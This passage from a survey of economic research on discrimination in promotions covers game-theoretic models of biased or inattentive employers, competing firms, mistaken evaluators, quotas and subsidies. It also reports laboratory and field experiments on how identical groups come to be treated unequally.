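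Favourable treatment encourages w here because she gets it when she has matched her rival. He is productive 70 percent of the time, so most of her effort goes into matching him. Doing so raises her chance of promotion from 5 to 37 percent without a quota, and from 10 to 56 percent with one. In Coate and Loury's model, favourable treatment discouraged B workers because the employer met the quota by promoting those who had failed the test. An employer who chooses how to assess workers can meet the quota with less loss by favouring w when the two are level.

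The quota's effect depends on the cost of attention. At 0.30, the quota moves the players from discrimination to the impartial equilibrium with high effort. The employer's payoff rises from 0.792 to 0.827 and w's from 0.383 to 0.457, while m's falls from 0.574 to 0.457. At 0.40, the quota moves them to the equilibrium in which nobody tries. Again w gains and m loses, but the employer loses too, and the average productivity of the promoted worker falls from 0.845 to 0.804.

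In the second case, the employer has an incentive to return to discrimination as soon as the quota ends. Echenique and Li acknowledged in their 2023 draft that this casts doubt on how long the benefits would last. The theorem also establishes only which equilibria remain, not how quickly the players would reach one.

### Promising to look closely

Employers in the basic model can't commit to how carefully they will choose whom to promote. At λ = 0.40, the employer would like both workers to try, but if they did, he would promote the better one 92.4 percent of the time, which is not quite often enough to make their effort worthwhile. He could promise to be more careful, but the workers know he would avoid the extra work once they had made their choices.

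In an online appendix, Echenique and Li let the employer announce his strategy first and keep to it. They conclude that commitment makes discrimination easier to sustain. When λ is below λ*, the employer announces the same impartial strategy as before. When λ is above λ* but discriminatory equilibria still exist in the basic model, they argue that he will choose a biased strategy, even if he wants both workers to try.

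The argument for that second range is mistaken. It relies on the assumption that the best way to motivate both workers gives one of them just enough reason to try and the other more than enough. But averaging any biased strategy that motivates both with its mirror image, in which m and w swap places, produces an impartial strategy. This strategy still motivates both workers, picks the better one just as often, and uses no more attention. An employer who wants two identical workers to try therefore has no need to favour either.

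In the example, the employer could commit to promoting the better worker 93 percent of the time, less than one percentage point more often than he would without the commitment, and to splitting ties evenly. Both workers would then find high effort just worthwhile, and the employer would earn 0.807, compared with 0.771 from discrimination and 0.722 from impartiality without a commitment.

At 0.40, then, the employer prefers discrimination only because the workers don't trust him to look closely. Kamphorst and Swank's manager would also gain from a binding promise to be impartial. A firm might make such a promise by fixing its appraisal procedure in advance, for instance by requiring several assessors or a minimum number of work samples, so that a busy manager can't skip steps later.

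When attention costs are higher still, the basic model has only an impartial equilibrium with low effort. Echenique and Li say that an employer who can commit to a strategy may then choose a biased one. They note that many countries forbid employers to announce such a strategy, but these laws do little about unannounced bias that arises from subjective appraisal.

### How attention is priced

The results depend on how mutual information measures attention. The same way of examining the workers takes more or less attention depending on what the employer already expects. If he is almost sure that m is at least as good as w, watching for exceptions takes little attention. Expecting w to work less therefore changes both how much attention he needs to compare the workers and what he is likely to find.

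Echenique and Li tried an information cost that doesn't depend on what the employer expects. They calculated the information in his strategy from fixed beliefs under which m and w are equally likely to be ahead. With this cost, X and Y are always equal, so both workers face the same incentive and no discriminatory equilibrium exists.

Echenique and Li also study a simpler kind of monitoring, in which the employer can pay a fixed fee to learn one worker's productivity for certain. He never needs to check both, because he can promote the worker he checks if that worker is productive and the other worker if not. Discrimination can still arise. With the chances in the worked example and a fee below 0.18, there is an equilibrium in which the employer checks only m. Then m works, because his effort affects whether he is promoted, and w doesn't, because the employer doesn't check her. The employer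 earns 0.88 minus the fee. If he chose at random whom to check, both would work and he would earn 0.91 minus the fee. Echenique and Li prove that discrimination is never the employer's preferred equilibrium under this kind of monitoring.

Which cost is more realistic depends on the workplace. A formal test or trial project takes about the same time regardless of the candidate, so its cost is closer to the fixed fee. Mutual information is closer to the cost for a manager who forms impressions over months and notices mostly what surprises him. Echenique and Li take no side in the wider debate over how to model the cost of information, but they repeated their calculations with another cost that depends on prior beliefs and found the same pattern of equilibria.

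### Nobody promoted, unequal costs and two jobs

The employer in the basic model must promote someone. Adding an option to promote nobody makes the equations much harder to solve, but Echenique and Li show that the employer's best strategy has the same form. If m works and w doesn't, w is the more likely choice only when she is strictly more productive. They judge from numerical examples that their main conclusions can still hold. In the worked example, the option makes no difference at the attention costs where discrimination is possible, as long as leaving the job empty is worth less than half as much as filling it with a productive worker. Finding out when both candidates were unproductive would take more attention than it was worth to the employer.

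The workers may also differ in their cost of effort. An equilibrium can favour the worker with the lower cost, as one would expect, but it can also favour the other. In the worked example, an equilibrium in which only w works can exist even if her cost is up to 14 percent higher than m's. The shared expectation that the employer will favour her can outweigh a modest real disadvantage. A difference in attitudes to risk has the same effect as a difference in costs, because it changes how much promotion is worth to each worker relative to the effort.

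The same mechanism can divide occupations by sex when there are two kinds of work. Suppose that either of two tasks may need doing, each requires its own skill, and the employer gives the task to one of two workers, m and w. In what Echenique and Li call a specialised equilibrium, m learns the first skill and w the second. The employer favours m for the first task and w for the second, so each has a reason to learn only the skill that others expect of them. The two tasks must be similar in cost and reward, because otherwise both workers would want the more rewarding skill. In the worked example, the effective cost of learning one skill, relative to its reward, must be at least 87.5 percent of the other's.

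If the two tasks are equally common and pay the same, each worker has an even chance of getting whichever task comes up, so neither is worse off on average. At an attention cost of 0.40, the employer would again earn 0.771, compared with 0.722 if neither worker learned anything. Overall promotion rates would show no discrimination, even though each worker would face a biased judge at one task. If the first task paid better, m would be better off on average.

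### Candidates judged one at a time

Competition for a single promotion is essential to these results. *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality* (Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull, 2023) studies a screener who judges each candidate separately. Candidates decide how much to invest in skill, and the screener decides how carefully to examine each one. The model typically has several equilibria, and identical people from different groups can be treated differently.

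In an invented example, an employer gains 1 from each qualified worker he promotes, loses 1 from each unqualified one, and can pay 0.1 to find out for certain whether a worker is qualified. Promotion is worth 1 to a worker. Becoming qualified costs 0.3 for 80 percent of each group and 1.5 for the rest. If the employer expects 80 percent of group A to be qualified, he examines every A worker and earns an average of 0.7 on each, more than the 0.6 he would earn by promoting them all without examining them. The workers with low costs become qualified, as he expected. If he thinks nobody in group B is qualified, he doesn't examine or promote any of them, so they have no reason to become qualified.

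The employer earns 0.7 on each A worker and nothing on each B worker, so he would rather have both groups in the good equilibrium. More generally, Echenique and Li point out that when an employer deals with each worker separately, the equilibrium he prefers with one worker is almost always the one he prefers with any other identical worker. He can still end up in a discriminatory equilibrium, but he has no reason to prefer it. But when the workers compete for one place, the way he pays attention to one affects the other, and his preferred equilibrium may require them to behave differently.

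A quota also works differently when the employer judges candidates one at a time. Fosgerau and colleagues found that a quota for a disadvantaged group can make the employer screen candidates more carefully and the group invest more, because it destabilises the equilibrium with the least screening and investment. Presumably an employer who has to promote some members of a group has more reason to find out which of them are qualified. In Echenique and Li's model, a quota can instead leave both workers making little effort.

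Fosgerau and colleagues also consider groups that differ from the start. An earlier version of their paper, Fosgerau's *Costly Screening and Categorical Inequality*, allows groups to differ in how hard they are to screen, in the bias they face and in how hard it is for them to acquire skill. An employer who finds one group harder to screen may examine its members less carefully, which gives them less reason to invest in skill. The employer's choice of how closely to look can therefore enlarge a real initial difference between the groups.

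## Small biases, competing firms and evaluators who learn wrongly, 2023–2026

In most of the models so far, identical groups can end up unequal even though nobody starts out biased. Three recent models instead assume a small bias or a fixed mistake and show how workers, firms and evaluators respond to it.

### A bias that only decides ties

In *Subtle Discrimination*, Ferreira and Pikulina (2024) study an employer who promotes the better-qualified candidate but tends to favour one group when two candidates are about equally good. They call a bias subtle if the employer could plausibly deny it. For example, a manager who passes over a slightly better-qualified woman can say he saw more potential in the man, and nobody else can check that impression. The bias is overt if no private impression could justify the choice. A subtle bias can be an extreme case of Becker's distaste, d, in which d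 is almost zero. Such an employer would give up nothing to favour a group, but could still favour it in every tie.

In their model, workers A and B each choose e, the probability of acquiring a skill that the employer can see. Choosing e lowers a worker's payoff by ke²/2, and promotion raises pay by W. If only one worker has the skill, that worker gets the promotion. If both or neither have it, A gets the promotion with probability ½ + β.

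If B is skilled, A's skill turns certain defeat into a tie, which raises A's chance by ½ + β. If B is unskilled, A's skill turns a tie into certain victory, which adds only ½ − β because A would probably have won the tie anyway. For B, the two gains change places. Writing σ for W/k, the best replies are

- e_A = σ(½ − β + 2βe_B)
- e_B = σ(½ + β − 2βe_A).

A wants to match a skilled rival, while B wants to avoid ties. The equations for their investments have only one solution. Who invests more depends on σ, the prize relative to the cost of competing for it, which Ferreira and Pikulina call the stakes of a career. B invests more than A if σ is below 1, and A invests more if it is above 1.

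Suppose A wins 90 percent of ties, so β = 0.4.

| Stakes, σ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment without bias, each worker | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Investment with bias, A / B | 0.20 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Chance of promotion with bias, A / B | 65% / 35% | 70% / 30% | 82% / 18% |
| Chance that at least one is skilled, without / with bias | 44% / 50% | 75% / 75% | 94% / 86% |

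When stakes are low, few workers acquire the skill and most contests are ties between unskilled candidates. B loses nearly all of these ties, so she invests to avoid them, while A can often win without investing. When stakes are high, A is usually skilled, so B can at best tie, and she will probably lose the tie. At stakes of 2, her investment falls to 0.42 even though the prize is bigger.

The low-stakes result depends on the employer always filling the job. If the job stays empty when neither candidate is skilled, A can no longer win by default, and B invests less than A whatever the stakes.

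Overt bias, where the employer promotes an unskilled A over a skilled B with probability δ, works differently. If it accounts for all of A's advantage in ties, both workers cut their investment equally, as they do after a head start in the standard tournament. Ferreira and Pikulina say that overt bias makes B less likely to invest more than A. But their formula implies that B invests more over a wider range of stakes, because overt bias raises the switching point from 1 to 1/(1 − δ).

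### Amplified, but not self-fulfilling

This inequality depends on the bias. If β is zero, both workers invest σ/2 and have equal chances. In an earlier version of the paper, Pikulina and Ferreira (2023) remark that a single equilibrium is rare in work on self-fulfilling discrimination.

The workers' responses can still magnify the bias. Fulghieri (2023), discussing the paper at a conference, also emphasised that a small source of discrimination can have a large effect. At stakes of 1.8, an employer who gives A 60 percent of ties ends up giving A 70 percent of promotions. Nearly two-thirds of the gap in promotion rates arises because A is skilled more often. A study that compared only equally skilled candidates would therefore miss most of the gap, as Cain warned.

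The same equations show what happens if B is wrong about the employer. Suppose the employer breaks ties fairly and A knows it, but B believes that β is 0.4. At stakes of 0.5, B invests 0.35 against A's 0.25 and wins 55 percent of promotions, so her pessimism is self-defeating. At stakes of 1.5, she invests 0.45 against A's 0.75 and wins only 35 percent, which partly confirms her fears. Filippin's mechanism, in which workers who expect bias reduce their effort, therefore operates in this model only when stakes are high.

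### Why firms choose opposite policies

Ferreira and Pikulina next let a firm choose both its promotion premium and its bias, for instance through the supervisors it appoints. As the table shows, bias at low stakes makes it more likely that at least one candidate is skilled, so the firm gets more for the same prize. At high stakes, bias wastes B's potential. They prove that the most profitable bias is either zero or the maximum, β = ½, except when stakes are so high that at least one candidate is certain to be skilled.

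The choice depends on θ, the value to the firm of promoting a skilled worker rather than an unskilled one, divided by k. If θ is 2, the firm earns 0.59 with maximum bias and 0.50 with none (in units of k). If θ is 3, it earns 1.27 with maximum bias and 1.33 with none. The more profitable policy switches at a θ of about 2.6, so two firms of almost equal productivity can adopt opposite policies. The published article, *Subtle discrimination* (2025), also concludes that the bias raises profits in low-productivity firms and lowers them in high-productivity ones.

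Bias usually hurts B even where it makes her work harder. When θ is 2, it cuts her payoff from 0.38 to 0.11. But when θ is barely above 1, bias can help her. At θ = 1.05, a fair firm would offer a premium of only 0.10, while a biased one would offer 0.38 to exploit B's extra effort, and her payoff would rise from 0.046 to 0.056.

These results assume that the firm can choose its bias freely and that workers know what it is. A biased firm must therefore let its workers learn about the bias, even though it would deny it in court.

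The 2023 version considers a mild remedy, in which a supervisor must write a short report whenever he promotes an A worker. The task is small enough that it would change his choice only when the candidates are tied. But firms that gain from bias would not adopt the rule voluntarily. A compulsory quota can equalise promotions, but Ferreira and Pikulina find that firms respond by lowering the stakes, and B still works harder than A for the same chance of promotion.

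### Bias in a competitive labour market

Workers who dislike a firm's promotion record can apply elsewhere. In *Biased Promotions*, Ferreira, Nikolowa and Pikulina (2026) let firms compete for workers by choosing pay and the number of entry-level jobs. Workers in this model choose where to apply but not how hard to work.

Each firm has one prestigious top job and can create as many entry-level jobs as it likes. Workers value extra pay more in the prestigious job, so they accept low pay at first for a chance of reaching it. Those who miss promotion leave. If a firm has n entry-level workers and a share q of them belong to group A, the chances of promotion are

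- for an A worker, [1 + (1 − q)β]/n
- for a B worker, (1 − qβ)/n.

All firms have the same β, which now ranges from 0 to 1, and they can't offer groups A and B different contracts. The table shows the model's solutions for the values that Ferreira and colleagues use in their charts. Each firm has two young workers, on average one from each group.

| | No bias | β = 0.5 | β above 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
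| Share of firms that are large | 100% | 56% | 39% |
| Entry-level workers per large firm | 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Share of those workers from group A | 50% | 64% | 100% |
| Chance of promotion in large firms, A / B | 50% / 50% | 43% / 24% | 39% / none apply |
| Pay in large firms, entry / top | 0.18 / 1.85 | 0.29 / 1.94 | 0.20 / 2.01 |
| Pay in small firms, entry / top | no small firms | 0.13 / 1.28 | 0.12 / 1.23 |
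| Lifetime utility, A / B | 1.37 / 1.37 | 1.57 / 0.37 | 1.13 / 0 |
| Profit per firm | 3.29 | 3.35 | 3.39 |

With a bias below about 0.28, all firms are alike. Above that, some firms hire only one entry-level worker at a time and always promote that worker. Bias makes no difference there because the worker has no rival. These small firms pay less, and only B workers apply. When β is 0.5, 44 percent of B workers are in small firms and the rest compete with A workers in large ones. Both groups have the same tastes, though an observer might conclude from this pattern that B workers prefer safe, modest careers.

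Most of the harm falls on B workers. As their prospects in large firms worsen, they accept less elsewhere, which lets every firm offer worse terms. Large firms also hire more entry-level workers for each top job, so A workers' chances fall too. At β = 0.5, A workers still gain from the bias. Above 0.64, A workers are worse off than with no bias, and about two-fifths of B workers have no job in any of these firms. Only the firms gain, even though they have not agreed to hold pay down.

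Becker's prediction that competition erodes discrimination fails in this model because every firm has the same bias and none can prove that it is fair. His argument relies on an unprejudiced firm that can attract the workers others mistreat. New firms may even make matters worse. When both kinds of firm exist, an entrant adds to the number of inefficiently small ones, and workers in both groups lose. Ferreira and colleagues accept that unbiased entrants would end the discrimination if workers could recognise them, so their model limits when Becker's claim holds but does not refute his logic.

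An earlier version of *Biased Promotions*, dated September 2025, says that each firm would individually prefer to be unbiased, although firms collectively profit from bias. If firms can pay to reduce their bias, the benefit to each depends on how many others do so. Several equilibria may then exist, including one in which no firm pays. Requiring firms to publish promotion rates could help if it allowed fair firms to show that they are unbiased.

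Bias would do no harm in this model if firms could openly refuse to hire one group, because they would split into A-only and B-only firms with identical pay and prospects. Ferreira and colleagues don't recommend this, and they leave out the wider damage that segregation can do, such as reinforcing stereotypes.

The inequality starts from the bias, since without it all firms would offer the same contract. But once the groups are fully separated, large firms employ no B workers and so have none to pass over for promotion. B workers stay away only because they believe these firms would favour A workers. A false belief would have the same effect, and, as in Filippin's self-confirming equilibrium, B workers would observe nothing that contradicted it.

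### An evaluator with the wrong explanation

In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, Echenique and Li (2025) consider an evaluator with a fixed, mistaken belief about a group's ability. He instead uses results to revise his view of how productive the group's effort is.

A worker's result is ability + b × effort + noise, where b measures how much effort contributes. The evaluator chooses the intensity of assessment, h, from 0 to 1, and closer assessment reduces the noise. Employers then use the result to estimate ability, and each extra point raises the worker's pay by h, so h plays the same role as Phelps's k. If effort a lowers the worker's payoff by a²/2, the worker chooses a = hb, and effort adds hb² to the average result.

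The worker knows b, but the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator wants workers to make an effort, so he assesses them more closely when he thinks effort is more productive. As an invented example, suppose the true b is 1 and the evaluator chooses h = x²/2, where x is his estimate of b. If he is right about everything, h and effort are both 0.5.

Now suppose he overestimates average ability by Δ. To make his beliefs fit the average result, he needs Δ + hx² = h, which gives

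x² = 1 − Δ/h.

An evaluator who overestimates workers' ability explains their disappointing results by concluding that effort matters little for them. If he underestimates their ability (Δ is negative), their results are surprisingly good, and he concludes that effort matters a great deal.

Echenique and Li look for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, everyone makes the best choice given their beliefs, and no other beliefs they are willing to consider would better fit the results of those choices. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far a predicted distribution is from the actual one. Unlike a self-confirming equilibrium, a Berk–Nash equilibrium allows beliefs to fit the observations imperfectly when people have ruled out the truth.

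The table applies this to errors of 0.05, a twentieth of the standard deviation of ability, assuming the evaluator never considers a value of b below 0.1.

| | Ability underestimated by 0.05 | Ability overestimated, mild outcome | Ability overestimated, severe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed productivity of effort, x | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Intensity of assessment, h | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.005 |
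| Actual effort | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.005 |
| Effort the evaluator infers | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.0005 |

A group whose ability the evaluator underestimates faces closer assessment and works harder than a group whose ability he overestimates. If employers pay only for ability, the underestimated group still earns less. Its good results do not correct the stereotype, because the evaluator credits them to effort. If employers also reward effort, the underestimated group may earn as much as the other group or more. Echenique and Li therefore warn that a closing pay gap doesn't prove that the stereotype has gone.

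When the evaluator underestimates ability, there is only one equilibrium. Closer assessment makes effort contribute more to results, so a smaller error about effort's productivity is enough to explain why results are better than expected. When he overestimates ability, beliefs and effort can spiral downward. He decides that effort matters little and assesses less closely, which reduces effort and makes him still more pessimistic. In the example, the mild and severe outcomes are both stable, and a belief of about 0.34 is the tipping point between them. The severe outcome is not self-confirming, since average results are 0.045 below what the evaluator predicts, but no belief he is willing to consider fits better.

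Both outcomes require an initial error about ability, because an evaluator who was right about ability would also learn the true value of b. With such an error, pessimism about effort can become self-fulfilling, and the damage may be disproportionately large.

The weak point is the assumption that nobody revises the belief about ability. Changing the intensity of assessment, h, would test that belief, because effort contributes more to results as h rises, while ability contributes the same amount. An evaluator with the wrong explanation would then find that it no longer fitted the results. The error is therefore most likely to last where assessment rarely changes.

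### Hiding the label or using it impartially

Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, are identical, but the evaluator overestimates A's ability by 0.15 and underestimates B's by 0.05. If he can't see the group labels, he treats everyone as an average worker, whose ability he overestimates by 0.05. Label-blind assessment therefore has the mild and severe outcomes in the table, with the same tipping point between them.

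Now let him see the labels but require him to assess both groups equally closely. Echenique and Li call this impartial, though it concerns how closely he looks and not, as elsewhere in this report, who wins promotion. He can form a separate view of effort in each group, and sets

h = ½ × (½x_A² + ½x_B²).

B's results are always better than the evaluator expects, so his estimate of x_B never falls below 1. This keeps h at 0.25 or more for both groups and prevents the spiral. The only equilibrium has h = 0.44, with beliefs of 0.81 for A and 1.05 for B. He keeps his stereotypes, but both groups make the same effort, 0.44, as in the mild label-blind outcome.

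Echenique and Li prove that label-aware assessment has a single, stable equilibrium when errors about ability are small enough. They also state in the theorem that encouraging closer assessment increases the evaluator's errors about effort. This appears to be a mistake, because it contradicts their result for a single group and because the error Δ/h in the formula above shrinks as h rises.

The rule may be difficult to enforce, since an outsider would have to observe how closely a manager looked at each worker. Its advantage over label-blind assessment also depends on whether the evaluator overestimates or underestimates workers' ability on average. If the evaluator underestimates it, label-blind assessment also has a single equilibrium, and hiding the labels carries no risk of a spiral.

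## Tests in the laboratory and the workplace, 2005–2026

In real workplaces, groups differ in schooling, family duties and past treatment, so a gap in effort can have many causes. In a laboratory, the groups can start out identical. Experimenters typically assign people at random to be employers, "green" workers or "purple" workers, pay them according to their choices, and observe whether colour begins to affect those choices.

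### Do identical groups drift apart?

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) presents a classroom game close to Coate and Loury's model, with colours as the group labels. *Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005), a survey of experiments, describes sessions in which purple workers started at a disadvantage. For the first ten rounds, investing cost green workers between 0 and 50 cents and purple workers between 50 cents and a dollar. After that, the range was 0 to a dollar for everyone. The players knew only that costs were random.

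In every session, green workers invested more than purple workers during the first ten rounds, and employers hired more of them. The average cost of investing then became 50 cents for both groups, down from 75 cents for purple workers and up from 25 cents for green workers. Investing now looked cheap to purple workers, and their investment surged, while green workers invested less. In one session the purple workers overtook the green ones and stayed ahead, and the same reversal happened in a classroom.

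In another session the original gap lasted. Employers there took about ten rounds to respond to the rise in purple investment, because they never found out whether the workers they rejected had invested. Four of the six employers treated the colours differently. Two hired green workers but not purple ones when test results were bad, and two did so when results were mixed. A group's early disadvantage can therefore persist, fade or even reverse.

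De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, suspected that competition was the missing factor. They divided 144 students in Amsterdam into twelve sets, each with four employers, four green workers and four purple workers. In six sets, an employer met one applicant at a time, while in the other six, a green and a purple worker competed for each job. Neither colour had a handicap in any of the 50 rounds. Investing cost between 0 and 100 points and raised the chance of a high test result from 25 to 75 percent, and a job was worth 150 points.

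With one applicant at a time, the theory allows a stable impartial equilibrium in which 75 percent of each colour invest. With two applicants, 55 percent of each colour invest in the impartial equilibrium, and the employer tosses a coin when both test well. This equilibrium is unstable, like the one in the two-worker example at the start of the report. If employers come to think slightly better of green workers, eventually 75 percent of green workers invest and no purple workers do.

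| Gap in hiring rates between the two colours | One applicant | Two competing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| After a high test result, all rounds | 3 points | 26 points |
| After a high test result, last 25 rounds | 5 points | 32 points |
| When both applicants had high results, last 25 rounds | does not arise | 50 points |

The researchers labelled a colour "advantaged" after the fact if employers had hired it more often, so some gap would appear by chance alone. The meaningful result is the large difference between the columns. The advantaged colour was green in six sets and purple in six. In four of the six competitive sets, the colour that invested a little less at first had fallen behind by about round 10 and never recovered.

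In the second half of the experiment, the disadvantaged workers still invested 52 percent of the time, where the simple theory predicts zero. De Haan and colleagues trace this to the 10 employers out of 24 who ignored colour, even though it cost them about a tenth of their earnings when both applicants tested well. The other employers also nearly always hired a disadvantaged worker who had tested better than the rival. They discriminated in ties, much as Ferreira and Pikulina's subtly biased employer does, but they did so because workers of the favoured colour really had invested more. When the researchers added the colour-blind employers to their model, it predicted that 40 percent of the disadvantaged workers would invest, which is closer to what they saw.

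The published version, *Discrimination in the labour market* (2017), reaches the same conclusion about competition. The 2011 version also offers support from outside the laboratory. Women's unemployment exceeds men's by the widest margin in Spain, Greece and Italy, which have the highest overall unemployment of the OECD countries in its data. Scarce jobs mean more competition, but those countries also differ from the rest in many other ways.

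In Amsterdam, the first small difference between the colours was an accident. A 1987 experiment by Davis, which Anderson and colleagues describe, suggests one way that group size could produce such a difference. Subjects watched random draws from two identical populations, with about 80 percent of the draws coming from the larger one. When subjects could then choose, they took about 60 percent of their draws from the larger population, though this result was only weakly significant. The share was about 70 percent if a sheet had listed the best draw from each population in every round. A bigger group produces more outstanding candidates because it has more candidates, and employers may remember the best ones.

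### What a temporary subsidy leaves behind

Coate and Loury's case for temporary help depends on whether a group that has escaped a bad equilibrium stays out of it. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) tested this in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine. In their simpler game, which has no test, a worker decides whether to invest while a firm, seeing only the worker's colour, decides whether to hire. When costs are equal, investing is worthwhile only if the worker is at least two-thirds sure of being hired, and hiring is worthwhile only if the firm is at least two-thirds sure that the worker has invested.

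Each session had four stages. In the first, investing cost purple workers too much to ever be profitable. In the second, costs were equal. In the third, firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, and the subsidy ended in the fourth. With a small subsidy, hiring a purple worker was worthwhile if the firm saw at least a one-half chance that the worker had invested, down from two-thirds. A large subsidy made hiring purple workers profitable whether or not they had invested.

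| Hiring rate, green / purple | Small subsidy, 10 rounds | Large subsidy, 10 rounds | Small subsidy, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: unequal costs | 91% / 14% | 90% / 17% | 84% / 10% |
| Stage 2: equal costs | 89% / 52% | 90% / 54% | 83% / 63% |
| Stage 3: subsidy | 73% / 70% | 72% / 86% | 69% / 85% |
| Stage 4: no subsidy | 72% / 42% | 78% / 52% | 71% / 63% |

Every subsidy closed or reversed the gap, but the gap returned in every version. Investment followed a similar path. In the first version, the share of purple workers who invested rose from 7 percent to 50 percent and then 65 percent, before falling to 48 percent.

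The researchers also paid players to report their beliefs accurately. The reports show that the gap returned when the subsidy ended because the subsidy had changed firms' hiring but hardly changed their beliefs. Players' choices were the best reply to their stated beliefs 85 percent of the time. During the small ten-round subsidy, firms were confident enough to hire a purple worker without it in only 42 percent of their encounters, compared with 47 percent during the large subsidy and 67 percent during the long one.

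Dianat and colleagues conclude that the long subsidy had a somewhat more lasting effect. The hiring gap shrank from 20 points before the subsidy to 8 after it. But firms hired 63 percent of purple workers both before and after, so the gap narrowed only because they hired fewer green workers. The investment gap grew from 8 points to 13, though neither figure was statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether the colour groups had settled into different equilibria in the second stage or were still learning. Only 12 percent of purple workers never invested in that stage. The players' screens showed average behaviour since the first round, including the rounds with unequal costs. If purple workers invested 7 percent of the time for ten rounds and 50 percent for the next ten, the screen would show an average of about 29 percent, well below their current rate. The design therefore made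 reputations lag behind behaviour, as they may also do outside the laboratory.

This game can't produce a patronising equilibrium, because workers have the most reason to invest when they are certain to be hired. A 2013 experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd stayed closer to Coate and Loury's model, in which an easy promotion weakens that incentive. According to Dianat and colleagues, workers in that experiment invested significantly more after a quota ended than while it was in force. The two results are consistent, because whether help encourages or discourages effort depends on whether effort still matters once the help is in place.

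### How workers respond to expected bias

In Filippin and Guala's experiment, players from different groups bid for a cash prize. The auctioneers saw the bids exactly and earned the same whoever won, but they broke ties in favour of their own group. Bidders from other groups noticed the bias and bid significantly less, and their earnings declined as the game went on. Outsiders who bid less lose contests that would otherwise have been tied, in addition to the ties they lose because of the auctioneer's bias.

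In Filippin's earlier experiment, workers who wrongly expected bias recovered as they learned the truth. These bidders correctly expected the auctioneers to be biased, so learning the truth could not reassure them. Competition would not push the biased auctioneers out, because favouring their own group in a tie costs them nothing.

Other workers respond to expected bias by trying harder. In *Strategic Discrimination in Hierarchies*, Duell and Landa (2019) divided students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In each of 20 rounds, a worker received a random ability of 1, 2 or 3 and chose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. The result was the sum of the two, plus or minus a little luck. A supervisor saw only the result and the worker's group, then decided whether to award a bonus, which cost the supervisor nothing. The supervisor earned more by correctly guessing whether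 ability or effort had contributed more.

About three-quarters of the supervisors tied the bonus to results. To earn it, workers in the supervisor's own group needed an average result of 3.9, and those in the other group needed 4.6. Supervisors credited a good result to effort 56 percent of the time for their own group and 43 percent for the other. Another 38 students played a version without the bonus, in which supervisors credited effort 80 percent of the time for their own group and 79 percent for the other. Duell and Landa infer that the asymmetry came from how supervisors thought the bonus would affect workers' effort, not from a general prejudice about who works hard.

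If so, the supervisors acted on an expectation that the workers did not fulfil. Workers made almost the same effort for both kinds of supervisor, and the difference of 0.05 on the three-point scale was not statistically significant. Those who expected a higher standard tended to work harder, by about 0.2 for each extra point they thought the supervisor would demand. Workers who expected very high demands from the other group, and lower ones from their own, seemed to give up, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. The attribution gap is also somewhat uncertain, because it was the only main result that was not stable between the first and second halves of the sessions.

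Similar evidence comes from academia. Hengel's 2022 study found that female authors invest more in the quality of their writing. Echenique and Li cite this finding alongside their model of a mistaken evaluator, which predicts that women may work harder than men. In Ferreira and Pikulina's model, too, the disfavoured worker invests more when the stakes are low. A study that tested only for discouragement could miss this kind of discrimination, because the people it harms may outperform their colleagues.

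### Favouritism after the decision

In Kamphorst and Swank's model, a manager without prejudice favours one worker to protect morale. Ďuriník, Morita and colleagues (2023), in *Promotions and Group Identity*, asked whether employers in the laboratory had any such reason for favouring a worker. In their first experiment, an employer chose between a candidate from the employer's own group and one from another group, knowing how productive each would be. Employers tended to promote their own group's candidate when the two were equally productive. Some did so even when that candidate was less productive, though less often as the gap in productivity grew.

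In the second experiment, the candidates were equally productive, but after the promotion decision both chose how hard to work. Promoted workers tried harder than those who missed out. Among workers who missed out, those from outside the employer's group made less effort than similar workers in a version without groups. The employers predicted all this correctly. On average, they expected about the same total effort whichever candidate they promoted, but they still mostly chose the one from their own group. Many did so even when they expected more effort if they promoted the other candidate, which Becker's theory of a taste for discrimination can explain but concern for morale can't.

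Favouritism can nevertheless benefit employers. In *Discrimination as favoritism*, Dickinson, Masclet and Peterle (2017) had 192 students in Rennes play in small societies of two employers, four workers and two unemployed people. In some sessions employers ranked the people they wanted to hire, and in others the computer assigned jobs at random. Employers ranked their own group higher, and the study found some evidence that they gained from it through greater effort. This is another way in which favouritism can create its own justification, since workers may work harder for an employer who favours them.

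The people left without jobs could spend part of their own money to destroy other people's earnings. They destroyed significantly more when they knew an employer's ranking had put them out of work. Destroying earnings in a laboratory is a crude proxy for social unrest, but it represents a cost that would not appear in the employer's accounts.

### Supermarket cashiers and schoolteachers

In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain. Shifts were assigned almost at random, so good cashiers were about as likely as weak ones to work under a more biased manager. The main finding, as Dianat and colleagues summarise it, was that minority workers performed worse under the more biased managers. According to Li's *The Costs of Workplace Favoritism* (2019), Glover and his co-authors also surveyed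 the employees to find out why. The explanation with the most support was that biased managers interacted little with their minority staff.

This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the everyday sense, in which a manager who thinks little of some workers gets less from them. It is not Arrow's equilibrium, because the same kind of worker produced different amounts under different managers. The damage therefore came from particular managers and not from a reputation that every employer shared. Neglect during the shift may have been enough to lower the workers' output, even if they were not thinking about promotion.

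Li studied promotions in the public high schools of four Chinese cities between 2001 and 2017. Teachers there apply for a senior title, and the principal's recommendation strongly influences the decision. Li grouped teachers by social ties, counting as insiders those who came from the same city as the principal or had attended the same college. When a new principal arrived, different teachers became insiders. Insiders were twice as likely to be promoted as colleagues with similar applications and teaching records.

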